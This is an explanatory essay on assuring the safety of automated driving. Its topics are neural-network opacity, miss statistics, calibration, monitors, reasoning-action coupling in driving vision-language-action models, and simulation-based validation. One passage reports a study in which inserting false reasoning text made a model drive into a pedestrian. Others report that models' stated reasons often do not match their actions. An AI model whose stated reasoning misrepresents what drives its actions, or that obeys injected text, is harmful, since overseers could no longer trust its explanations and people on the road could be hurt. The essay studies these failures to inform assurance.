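A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program changes the parameters little by little until the outputs mostly match the labels people have given to example images. Engineers can read every parameter afterwards and repeat every calculation. The network is opaque in the sense that they cannot use this to predict what it will output for an image they have not tried.

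### Missing specifications, unreadable reasoning and brittleness

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists fourteen concerns about the neural networks used for perception. Three of them are often all called opacity, although they need different remedies.

Nobody can write down everything a pedestrian might look like. People crouch, carry ladders and stand half hidden behind vans, and a full description would have to be written in terms of pixels. The training images therefore serve as the specification, and whatever they leave out stays undefined, which is an extreme case of specification insufficiency. Many datasets contain no riders of electric scooters, for example, so a detector trained on them will generally classify these riders as pedestrians. The training objective doesn't supply the missing specification either,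 because a standard one penalises a network as much for mistaking a person for road surface as for mistaking a bus for a truck.

The network's reasoning is also unreadable. By contrast, in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used simulations of an automated parking system to derive readable rules for when the system may operate. One rule, for higher speeds in heavy rain, allows operation when the fog value is below about 2,615 and forbids it above that. If the value is visibility in metres, as in the accompanying table of limits, the rule looks backwards, because it lets the car drive in thicker fog and stops it in thinner fog.

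When a program learns readable rules from data, a reviewer can notice a mistake in them in a minute and ask about it, so learning alone does not make software unreadable. But Nolte and colleagues note that current neural networks have up to trillions of interacting parameters. If the same mistake were spread across those parameters, someone would have to find it by testing.

A network is brittle if a change to its input that a person would consider irrelevant can greatly change its output. Abrecht and colleagues cite a case in which adding a guitar to a picture of a monkey made a network detect a person. A reviewer can show that a written braking rule always brakes slightly harder when the distance is slightly shorter, but a network's correct outputs for two similar images don't guarantee a correct output for a third.

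Mathematical proof would be the natural alternative to inspection, and formal methods have already worked for path-planning and decision-making software. But *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports that safety and machine-learning experts at a 2024 seminar thought formal models of neural networks were unlikely to become feasible.

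### Why a test score is not a crash rate

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on 10,000 driving images. It detected 16,101 of the 24,650 people in them, or 65%. Many of the people it missed were probably too far away to matter, and a moving car has many frames in which to detect somebody, so the detector's miss rate does not measure how often a car using it would hit people. The experts at the 2024 seminar considered a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms, because safety is a property of the whole vehicle.

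A good score can also mislead. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 frame out of 1,000, and the car cannot stop in time if the detector misses that person in ten consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is so small that it would never happen in any fleet.

Now suppose that one person in 10,000 wears an inflatable dinosaur costume, and that the detector misses this costume in every frame. These people account for only a tenth of all misses. If the detector does slightly better on everyone else, its overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. But the chance that it misses a randomly chosen person ten times in a row is 1 in 10,000.

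More generally, let wⱼ be the share of people in condition j, and mⱼ the chance that the detector misses such a person in a single frame. If misses are independent within each condition, the chance of missing someone in k frames running is

Σ wⱼmⱼᵏ

With k = 1, this is the ordinary test score. With k = 10, a condition in which the detector misses half of all frames contributes about a thousandth of its share (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), one in which it misses 90% contributes about a third, and one in which it misses every frame contributes all of it. So the danger comes almost entirely from the few conditions in which the detector nearly always fails, and these may hardly affect the test score.

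Tracking software joins the detections from successive frames into a path for each object, so it can bridge short gaps in detection. The standard tracking model treats each detection as independent of earlier ones. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) tries to remove this assumption. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

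Experiments with simulated errors also suggest that the length of gaps in detection matters most. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle while its detections of that vehicle dropped in and out. Detecting the vehicle more often prevented collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps affected collisions much more.

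### Turning a vehicle target into a detector target

This makes it hard to choose an acceptance criterion for a detector. Suppose a person is in the vehicle's path once every 1,000 miles, and the developer will accept one collision with an undetected person per 100 million miles. The detector may then miss the person for ten frames in a row in only one of every 100,000 encounters. If misses are independent, it can miss about 32% of all frames and still meet the target, since 0.316¹⁰ is 10⁻⁵. If it misses a given person in either every frame or none, it can miss only 0.001% of frames. The two limits differ by a factor of about 30,000, and the developer cannot tell from an average per-frame score which is closer to the truth.

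*The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case that connects errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors, with a separate formula for each condition. In one example, a car turns left in front of oncoming traffic. If the detector misplaces the oncoming vehicle in frame after frame, the car can misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn when it should wait. Rain can cause a series of such errors, so the formula for rain has to allow for errors that share a cause.

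ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, covers models that produce predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". It sets out processes for developing these models and monitoring them throughout their working life. Nolte and colleagues point out, however, that it assumes the developer has already analysed the risks of the whole vehicle and derived requirements from them. It does not explain how to connect those requirements to a network's test scores, so the developer has to account for the factor of 30,000 without its guidance.

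The AMLAS guidance (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, 2021) helps developers build a safety case for each stage of a learned component's life. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, the guidance stresses that the argument is meaningful only within the wider system and the conditions in which that system operates. The same article cites a learned function for which engineers built a convincing safety case, but that function was simple, and they could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. For a detector used on streets, such guidance makes it harder to forget a step, but a developer can complete every stage without testing an unusual case such as a person in a dinosaur costume.

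### Separate scores for separate situations

Herd and colleagues would replace the single score with one for each situation. Their results for people in the driving images include these:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

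If the detector had missed all 22 people in the fog, its overall score would have fallen only from 65.32% to 65.30%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate in fog is 8% to 45%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the low rate. But the interval may be too narrow, because the 22 people could come from only a few images. Herd and colleagues trained the detector themselves, so these percentages do not describe any company's cars.

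The method weights each situation by how often it occurs and adds the results. The estimate is again 65%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because thousands of clear-day cases no longer obscure how little is known about fog. An engineer can then collect more data on foggy mornings or keep the vehicle off the road until the fog lifts.

The method clearly improves on a single average, but someone has to define the situations. If a triggering condition, such as a costume, doesn't belong to any of them, averaging still hides its effect.

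### How networks estimate their own uncertainty

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report. If these scores were reliable, a vehicle could slow down whenever they were low. A score of 90% is well *calibrated* if nine out of ten detections with that score are real. To measure calibration, engineers sort detections into bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ wᵢ|cᵢ − rᵢ|

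where wᵢ is the share of all detections in bin i, cᵢ is their average confidence, and rᵢ is the share of them that are real.

A detector can have a calibration error of zero and still be badly overconfident in fog. Suppose it reports 1,000 objects with 90% confidence, 950 in clear weather and 50 in fog. If 880 of the clear-weather objects and 20 of those in fog are real, then 900 of the 1,000 are real and the calibration error is zero, even though only 40% of the objects reported in fog are real. Calibration error is also calculated only from objects the detector reports, so it does not account for pedestrians the detector misses.

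Networks tend to be overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score by a constant T before converting it into a probability. In a yes-or-no decision, a raw score of 4 corresponds to 98%, and T = 2 reduces this to 88%. Engineers choose T using familiar data and then use the same value in all conditions, including snow. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Query2Uncertainty* that such corrections fail when conditions change because T is fixed.

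Their own method adjusts T according to how closely the detector's internal features for an object resemble those from training. They report better calibration than standard methods for a camera detector and a lidar detector, in both familiar and changed conditions. But because T must stay positive, their formula can at most double it, so the 88% in the example could not fall below 73%, however unfamiliar the object.

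Ensembles estimate uncertainty from disagreement. Engineers train several networks for the same task and compare their outputs. If M networks give probabilities pᵢ with an average of p̄, their disagreement is

V = (1/M) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

and a large V suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. *Dropout* imitates an ensemble with one network, which the computer runs several times on the same image with random parts switched off. Either way, each image takes several times as much computation, which is a problem for a car that has to react at once.

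Networks trained on the same images can also make the same mistake. If none of those images contained a dinosaur costume, five networks might each give a 2% probability that someone wearing one is a person. Their disagreement, V, would then be zero, and the car would have no warning of the mistake.

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tests how well a network's uncertainty estimates warn of errors when images change. It estimates uncertainty by skipping whole layers of the network at random, a method related to dropout, and tests it on general pictures instead of driving scenes. When the objects to detect were tattoos, the accuracy of the detector Faster R-CNN fell by about 76% and its uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. The accuracy of another detector, RT-DETR, fell by 69%, but its uncertainty rose only slightly. A car designed to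 slow down when uncertainty rose would have done so with Faster R-CNN but might not have with RT-DETR.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also check whether an input resembles the training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. One approach is to use the training data to estimate q(z), which measures how common each combination of internal features z is. The software raises an alarm when log q(z) falls below a threshold.

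*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe as an example of an unfamiliar input. According to the paper, detection has to cover not only unfamiliar objects but also unfamiliar surroundings and interactions between road users. Such interactions can occur even on a street that looks ordinary.

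False alarms limit the usefulness of detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the detector will raise about 500 false alarms for each correct one. To reduce them, the developer would have to make the detector less sensitive, and it would then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

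Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues describe a new road sign that requires vehicles to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops as it should. A network can also fail on an image that closely resembles its training data, and a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs would then give no warning.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine several of these signals in their parking system. The car measures light, rain and fog as it drives, and a probability model combines these measurements with estimates of how reliable the network and its data are. Confidence can then fall in fog even if the detector's own score stays high. This seems sensible because a rain sensor does not share the detector's weaknesses. But the measured conditions come from a hazard analysis, so they are limited to those somebody has already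 thought of.

### What an assessor can observe in each kind of system

In a modular system, the perception software passes a list of objects to the prediction and planning software. After a near miss with a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list, where the software predicted they would go and which path it selected, even if every module contains a neural network. The experts at the 2024 seminar thought modular and layered designs were easier to explain than black boxes, but did not settle how to balance explainability against the performance of end-to-end systems.

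An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a path for the vehicle. If it produces no intermediate list of objects, an engineer can see that the path endangered a pedestrian but not whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly.

Vision-language-action models also produce a path from images, but they output text too. Alpamayo 1.5, an open 10-billion-parameter model from the chip company Nvidia, outputs a sentence of reasoning followed by a path for the next 6.4 seconds. One of its sentences is "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." If such sentences really explained the paths, an assessor could read a network's reasoning.

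The text that a driving model produces alongside its path does not necessarily explain that path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that in some of these models, the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text.

### Do the stated reasons drive the car?

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 sentences from Alpamayo 1.5, along with the paths that followed them, and judged each by hand. They found 50 of the sentences unreliable, and 43 of those made claims about the scene that the images did not support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. Of the 52 sentences about following another vehicle, 40 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match the path that followed. These shares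 would differ in everyday driving because the researchers chose scenes for variety.

Of the 26 paths that did not match a reliable sentence, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did match.

A model's written reasoning may agree with its planned path even when the meaning of that reasoning has no effect on the path. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber AV Labs replaced the reasoning of several models with other text and measured how the path changed. Text and action agreed most closely in a model called ORION, but replacement text changed its path whether or not the text made sense. A passage that made the car brake shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

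Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in six seconds. In another test, a pedestrian stood in front of the vehicle while the researchers inserted text saying that the road was clear and the vehicle should accelerate. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the person was near the kerb and in three of four when the person was in the middle. Without the false text, it always stopped. It also stopped for a parked car that filled the lane, whatever the text.

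These tests used a simulator whose images differ from Alpamayo's training data, so Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to have less influence on real roads, where the model can interpret the images better.

The effect is smaller in recordings of real driving. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of the stated reasons in four models and compared the effect on the path with that of blanking out the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the reasons moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did. For ORION and AutoVLA, changing the meaning had an average effect of only about 3%, compared with about 16% for deleting the text or replacing it with dots.

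AutoVLA still went in the direction it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155. The Alpamayo figure is probably too low, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended. On a bend to the left, a car can move right within its lane and still end up on the left. Yu and colleagues found that mismatches were easier to detect when paths were compared with the lane instead of raw coordinates. The AutoVLA result is a warning to assessors that a model's words can match its driving in most scenes even when they have little bearing on how it drives.

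Asking a model questions is not a good substitute for inspection either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on what was causing a car's behaviour in a scene and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Models that answered well were no better at planning the right path for the changed scene.

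Developers can train a model to make its stated reasons match its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a trial on about 100,000 driving scenarios that rewarded the model for accurate paths and for reasons that a second learned model rated as faithful. An assessor would then have to trust the second model too. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that when reasons and actions are more closely linked, mistakes in the text can affect how the car drives. By contrast, a false statement that the road was clear would not have affected ORION's driving.

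### Independent monitors and second sensors

A safety monitor makes it less important to understand the network. The network proposes a path, and a small handwritten program checks it against fixed rules, such as a minimum distance to every object ahead. If the path breaks a rule, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers can review the monitor line by line, and the experts at the 2024 seminar considered it a good use for formal methods.

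The gain could be large. If the network proposes a dangerous path once per million miles and the monitor misses one in 100 of these, the vehicle will follow a dangerous path once per 100 million miles. But this assumes that the monitor and the network fail independently. To apply a distance rule, the monitor needs a list of objects and their positions. If that list comes from the detector that missed the dinosaur costume, the monitor will approve the dangerous path.

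*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) presents a model in which risk depends mainly on how often the driving policy, including its safety monitors, fails. Under the chosen parameters, perception failures were so rare that most of the risk came from hazards the car had detected correctly and then handled badly. This is a good reason not to work only on improving detectors. But the result depends on those parameters, and a detector with a low average failure rate can still consistently miss a particular kind of hazard.

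A second sensor can give the monitor its own list of objects. Lidar should detect a person as a solid object even if the camera network does not recognise them. Suppose that the camera and the lidar each miss one person in 10,000 for a whole encounter. If they fail independently, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. If heavy spray also blinds both sensors in one encounter per million, both miss the person about 100 times as often. Redundant sensors therefore help much more when a costume confuses the camera network than when bad weather affects both sensors. They also help less if a single network combines their data and can discard what both detected.

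Yu and colleagues tested a monitor that compares a model's stated reasons with its path. It caught most unsafe mismatches but often raised false alarms. It also cannot catch an unsafe path that matches the model's stated reasons, so it could only supplement other checks.

### Does a long good record make inspection unnecessary?

People can get a driving licence without anyone inspecting their brains. Waymo's vehicles have had three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Given that record, it is fair to ask why anyone should need to inspect how a self-driving system's learned components work.

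This argument holds for the same software on the same streets. The crash record already reflects a network's harmful quirks, even if nobody understands them, just as it reflects dangers that nobody listed. It is therefore more direct evidence of safety than any explanation of the network's reasoning could be.

The comparison with driving licences is weaker because an examiner watches a learner for perhaps half an hour and otherwise relies on extensive knowledge of people in general. The examiner can assume that somebody who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for a child dressed as a dinosaur, but with a network this has to be tested.

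The record also provides little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose one in 10,000 of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, or about 27,000 miles, was driven in dense fog. Even if none of its serious crashes happened in fog, the rule of three would only rule out rates above about 110 per million miles, more than 500 times the human average for all conditions. While fog stays that rare, it can't add much to the total harm. But if Waymo moved to a city where 1% of the miles were foggy, a rate of 110 per million in fog would produce 1.1 serious crashes per million miles overall, about five times the human rate.

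The real rate in fog is almost certainly far lower than that, but this judgement has to be based on engineering evidence, such as tests in fog, rather than on the record.

A good record is also of limited help with repairs. After retraining a network, a developer cannot show by inspecting it that the fault is gone or that no new one has appeared, whereas a programmer who corrects a written rule can work out which cases the changed line affects.

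### What to ask of a vehicle that nobody can inspect

Opacity alone is therefore no reason to stop a service from operating in conditions where it already has a long record. It matters more for a new service or new conditions, because the decision then depends on engineering evidence, and an average test score is weak evidence. A regulator could instead ask for the longest runs of missed frames in each situation and the number of cases behind each figure. If a situation has only 22 cases, as with the foggy images, the company could exclude it until there are more.

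The regulator could also have the company test whether its monitor is independent. On a closed track, engineers can delete a dummy pedestrian from the main detector's output and see whether the car still brakes. If it does, the detector's blind spots matter much less, and nobody has to find them all. If it doesn't, the car's safety depends on a network whose behaviour nobody can check by inspection.

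An end-to-end model without intermediate outputs should need stronger evidence from monitors and supervised driving, because an assessor can learn less from each of its mistakes. If the model outputs text with its planned paths, that text should not reduce the requirement unless the developer has shown that changing the text changes the driving in the way the text's meaning suggests. The developer would also have to show what happens when the text is wrong.

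## How far simulation can replace miles on the road

A developer whose foggy images contain only 22 people can wait for more fog or simulate it. In a simulation, the driving software runs in a computer model of the road. Engineers can run thousands of encounters with pedestrians in fog overnight and repeat each one exactly, and nobody gets hurt when the software fails.

Dangerous events are so rare on real roads, and driving involves so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about these events. Liu and Feng (2024) give this problem its name in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Improving the vehicle makes the problem worse, because a safer vehicle has to drive further before it has had enough crashes to measure.

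### From recorded drives to generated worlds

The simplest kind of simulation replays a recorded drive to new software. The sensor data are real, but the recorded traffic does not react to what the new software does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the car behind keeps moving as it did in the recording and may hit the simulated vehicle.

Engineers can reconstruct a real crash in simulation from police reports and photographs, replacing one of the drivers with the self-driving system. A program can also generate scenarios by choosing where the other vehicles are and what they do, which lets it search for situations that make the system fail.

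The newest kind of simulator is a learned world model, a neural network that generates what the sensors would record next, given what the vehicle does. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data, and the company has used it to simulate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo says the images from simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, and that a learned model can fill in what the cameras didn't record.

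However, the data the model fills in are predictions. Waymo presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants, so the simulated lidar data for an elephant are mostly guesswork.

### Importance sampling

Dangerous encounters would be as rare in a simulation of ordinary traffic as they are on the road. Engineers therefore make them much more common in the simulation and correct the results for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

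Suppose a car ahead swerves away at the last moment to reveal a stopped truck, and that this happens once in 100,000 drives. Engineers put it into half of 10,000 simulated drives. The software crashes in 2% of these 5,000 encounters, or 100 times. Each crash then gets a weight, which is the natural probability of the encounter divided by its probability in the simulation. Here that is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash probability per drive is the sum of the weights divided by the number of drives:

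(100 × 0.00002) / 10,000 = 2 in 10 million

Without importance sampling, it would take about 500 million simulated drives to see 100 such crashes. In general, if P(x) is the natural probability of a drive x and q(x) its probability in the simulation, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ Iᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

The 2% comes from the simulator, but the encounter's frequency of once in 100,000 drives has to come from another source. If the encounter actually happens three times in 100,000 drives, the true figure is 6 in 10 million rather than 2 in 10 million, and more simulation won't correct the error. The estimate also leaves out any encounter that nobody modelled, however deadly.

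Simulated drives can miss a rare encounter even when engineers have modelled it. Suppose another encounter occurs once in a million drives and always ends in a crash, raising the true crash rate from 2 to 12 in 10 million. If the engineers don't realise it is dangerous and leave it at its natural frequency, there is about a 99% chance that it won't appear in their 10,000 drives. They will then report a rate of 2 in 10 million, and the 100 crashes they did see will make that figure look precise.

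Long drives cause a further difficulty because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for every manoeuvre in it. If engineers double the probability of each of 20 manoeuvres, a drive containing all 20 has a weight of about one in a million. Weights then differ so much between drives that a few crashes can determine the whole estimate. Early methods therefore worked mainly for short scenes with few vehicles.

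### Thousands of times fewer tests

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues found a way round this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous. The other cars always behave as cars do in recorded traffic, and so does that car at most moments, so nearly all the ratios stay close to 1. The network learned only from critical moments, which in one highway experiment meant skipping 99.8% of the time steps.

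In that experiment, a simulated vehicle drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Measuring its crash rate to within 30% would take 190 million tests in natural traffic, but took about 91,000 with the trained cars, or 2,100 times fewer. The trained cars caused a crash in about 3 tests per 1,000, some 20,000 times the natural rate, but after weighting, their rate agreed with the natural one. The natural rate came from about 234 million tests, which works out at only 37 crashes. The comparison therefore could not have detected an error much smaller than a third. A network trained in a different way underestimated the crash rate.

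A real car running open-source software then drove around two test tracks, with simulated traffic added around it. After 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, the estimates were as precise as they would have been after more than 20 million tests on each in natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, meaning that they match, on average, the results in simulated natural traffic. That simulated traffic is itself a model, and it covers mainly road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers that engineers commonly use to describe a driving scenario. It leaves out weather and temporary changes to the road, so the floods and construction zones behind Waymo's 2026 recalls would not have affected the estimated crash rate.

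Researchers have more recently tried to make the generated crashes more informative. A program rewarded for causing collisions may swerve into the vehicle being tested in a way no driver could avoid. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to cause crashes that a careful and competent driver, a standard taken from a UN regulation, would have avoided. On city streets, 88.7% of its crashes met that condition, about twice the share for the best earlier method tested. The share depends on how the careful driver is modelled, and only 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three models tried. On roundabouts, the 88.7% figure fell to 57.5%. These percentages describe the quality of the test scenarios and are not crash rates.

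### Replaying ten years of fatal crashes

Waymo's best-known simulation study avoids having to invent scenarios by starting from real fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know that the client was Waymo, reconstructed the crashes. The team could use 72 of them and excluded the others for reasons such as missing records or a speed limit above 45 miles per hour.

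In each crash, the researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They positioned and timed the Waymo vehicle so that the vehicles would still collide if nobody reacted, and started it far enough back to drive normally before the danger appeared. The other driver never tried to avoid the crash, which made the test harder for Waymo. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

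| Driver replaced | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who initiated the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The 100% for initiators is limited evidence of safety, because these drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic, which Waymo designs its software not to do. The result confirms that the software obeys those rules in Chandler. But humans caused all the crashes in the sample, so it would not include a vehicle that drives into floodwater or stops in a freeway lane because of a routing error. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may fail in ways that people do not.

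The 82% for responders is more informative, but also more uncertain. With 39 cases, the 95% interval runs from 66% to 92%, even if every simulation is accurate. The software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre. The original drivers may have been distracted, or the simulated task may have been easier, since police records rarely describe the surrounding traffic, which may have blocked the driver's view. The simulated sensors also performed as real ones do on average, so the simulation left out the persistent misses that make a detector dangerous.

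In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Both fatal crashes in Waymo's driverless record up to June 2026 also began that way. This small check on the study shows that the simulation was right about at least one kind of crash that the software could not prevent.

A follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared the software with Waymo's model of an attentive human driver. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the human model removed 84%. However, the human model starts each conflict at the speed and position Waymo's software had chosen, according to Waymo's summary of the study. The comparison therefore covers only the last moments before a collision.

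A developer's own simulation is most credible when outsiders could have seen it fail. Waymo's study covered a full list of local deaths, used another firm's reconstructions, and reported the crashes that still happened in simulation. But nobody outside Waymo can rerun the simulations without its software and simulator.

### Where simulated and real driving differ

The crash rate that a simulation estimates can be written as

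R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

where fᵢ is how often encounter i happens and cᵢ is the chance that it ends in a crash. Errors in the two multiply. If the frequency is uncertain by a factor of three and the crash probability by a factor of two, an estimate of 2 in 10 million could mean anything from 0.3 to 12.

Simulators rely on road data to set how often events occur. According to *Simulation City* (2021), Waymo updates its simulated environments with what its fleet records every day. This should work well for common encounters, such as those with scooters, but badly for events the fleet has encountered once or never.

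The crash probability depends on how other road users react. A simulation will understate the danger of a taxi that stops abruptly if the simulated drivers behind it always brake in time, and overstate it if they never brake. This is a serious weakness for Waymo in particular, since most of its injury crashes involve someone hitting its car from behind. The number of these crashes that a simulation predicts depends largely on how it models inattentive humans.

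How far simulation can replace road miles also depends on whether simulated sensor data affect the software as real data would. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested this with a small robot car on indoor tracks and a detailed simulation of both. The study ran two driving systems, an end-to-end one that used a camera and a modular one that used a depth sensor. It also tried two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In the first, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, it received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the track, for the courses on which the test methods disagreed.

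| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation predicted too many failures on the first course and too few on the other two. The samples are small: if the modular system had the same failure rate in both settings, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 failures would happen about 8% of the time. But the experimenters traced the real failures to perception. When they gave the modular system the obstacles' exact positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulated car's steering was also wrong, with left turns about 45% too tight, but that mattered less.

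No combination of system and course failed in both simulation and reality. The average failure rates, 17% over 29 runs in simulation and 24% over 29 runs in reality, are similar enough to hide this mismatch.

The experiment's vehicles were toy-sized and ran simple software, and a company's simulator is surely much better. The experiment is still a good reason to compare simulated and real results case by case.

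### What a realism score of 99.7% means

Waabi, a self-driving company, makes such comparisons. Its founder Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes recreating real drives in the company's simulator, running the same software version in both, and measuring how far apart the two paths are:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. Urtasun argues that matching paths matters more than matching averages, because a vehicle could brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road but for different reasons. The robot-car results support her argument.

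But the score is also an average. If the simulator matched reality perfectly in 997 of 1,000 drives and was completely wrong in the other three, the score would still be 99.7%, and those three might be the only dangerous ones. The published examples are ordinary highway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes to let someone merge. If "relative" means relative to the distance travelled, an error of 0.3% over a 300-metre drive would be 90 centimetres, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

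Someone deciding whether to trust a simulator needs to know how often a vehicle passes in simulation and fails in reality. By the rule of three, developers would need about 300 real failures, and the simulator would have to reproduce all of them, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of real failures. A good vehicle will not fail that many times on the road, so developers would have to provoke failures on closed tracks, using dummies and blocked sensors.

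Few studies have fully measured how simulation differs from reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of these differences, of which 179 tried to reduce them. Only three reported measurements of all four things that matter: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even these measurements don't establish that a flaw in one caused a wrong result in another. The survey recommends creating public sets of paired tests that report every combination of pass and fail.

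### Do billions of simulated miles show that a vehicle is safe?

Waymo says that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, far more than the 275 million miles without a death that RAND asked for. Using those virtual miles to settle the question that road miles cannot requires several further assumptions.

One is that a simulated mile is worth as much as a real one. Three billion simulated miles without a death would support a bound of one death per billion miles in the simulated world. If s is the random variation in a single test, n the number of tests and b the simulator's own error, the typical error of the estimate is

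√(s²/n + b²)

Simulating billions of miles makes the first term tiny but doesn't change b. The number n can also overstate how much has been tested, because a million simulated pedestrian crossings may be slight variations on one.

The argument also assumes that simulated dangers occur in the right proportions. Developers choose to simulate difficult situations, so the raw crash rate in simulation could be far above or below the real one. A world model makes this harder to correct because it can generate an elephant on request without indicating how often one appears on real roads. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who oversamples rare events has to recalibrate those events' probabilities, and that no calibration can account for a hazard the model does not represent.

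Testing in simulation also assumes that the simulator is independent of the software it tests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company uses simulation for both training and testing. Software trained in a simulator can learn to rely on its quirks, such as simulated drivers who always give way, and will then do well in tests that have the same quirks. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate world models, and Philip Koopman asked where the ground truth was.

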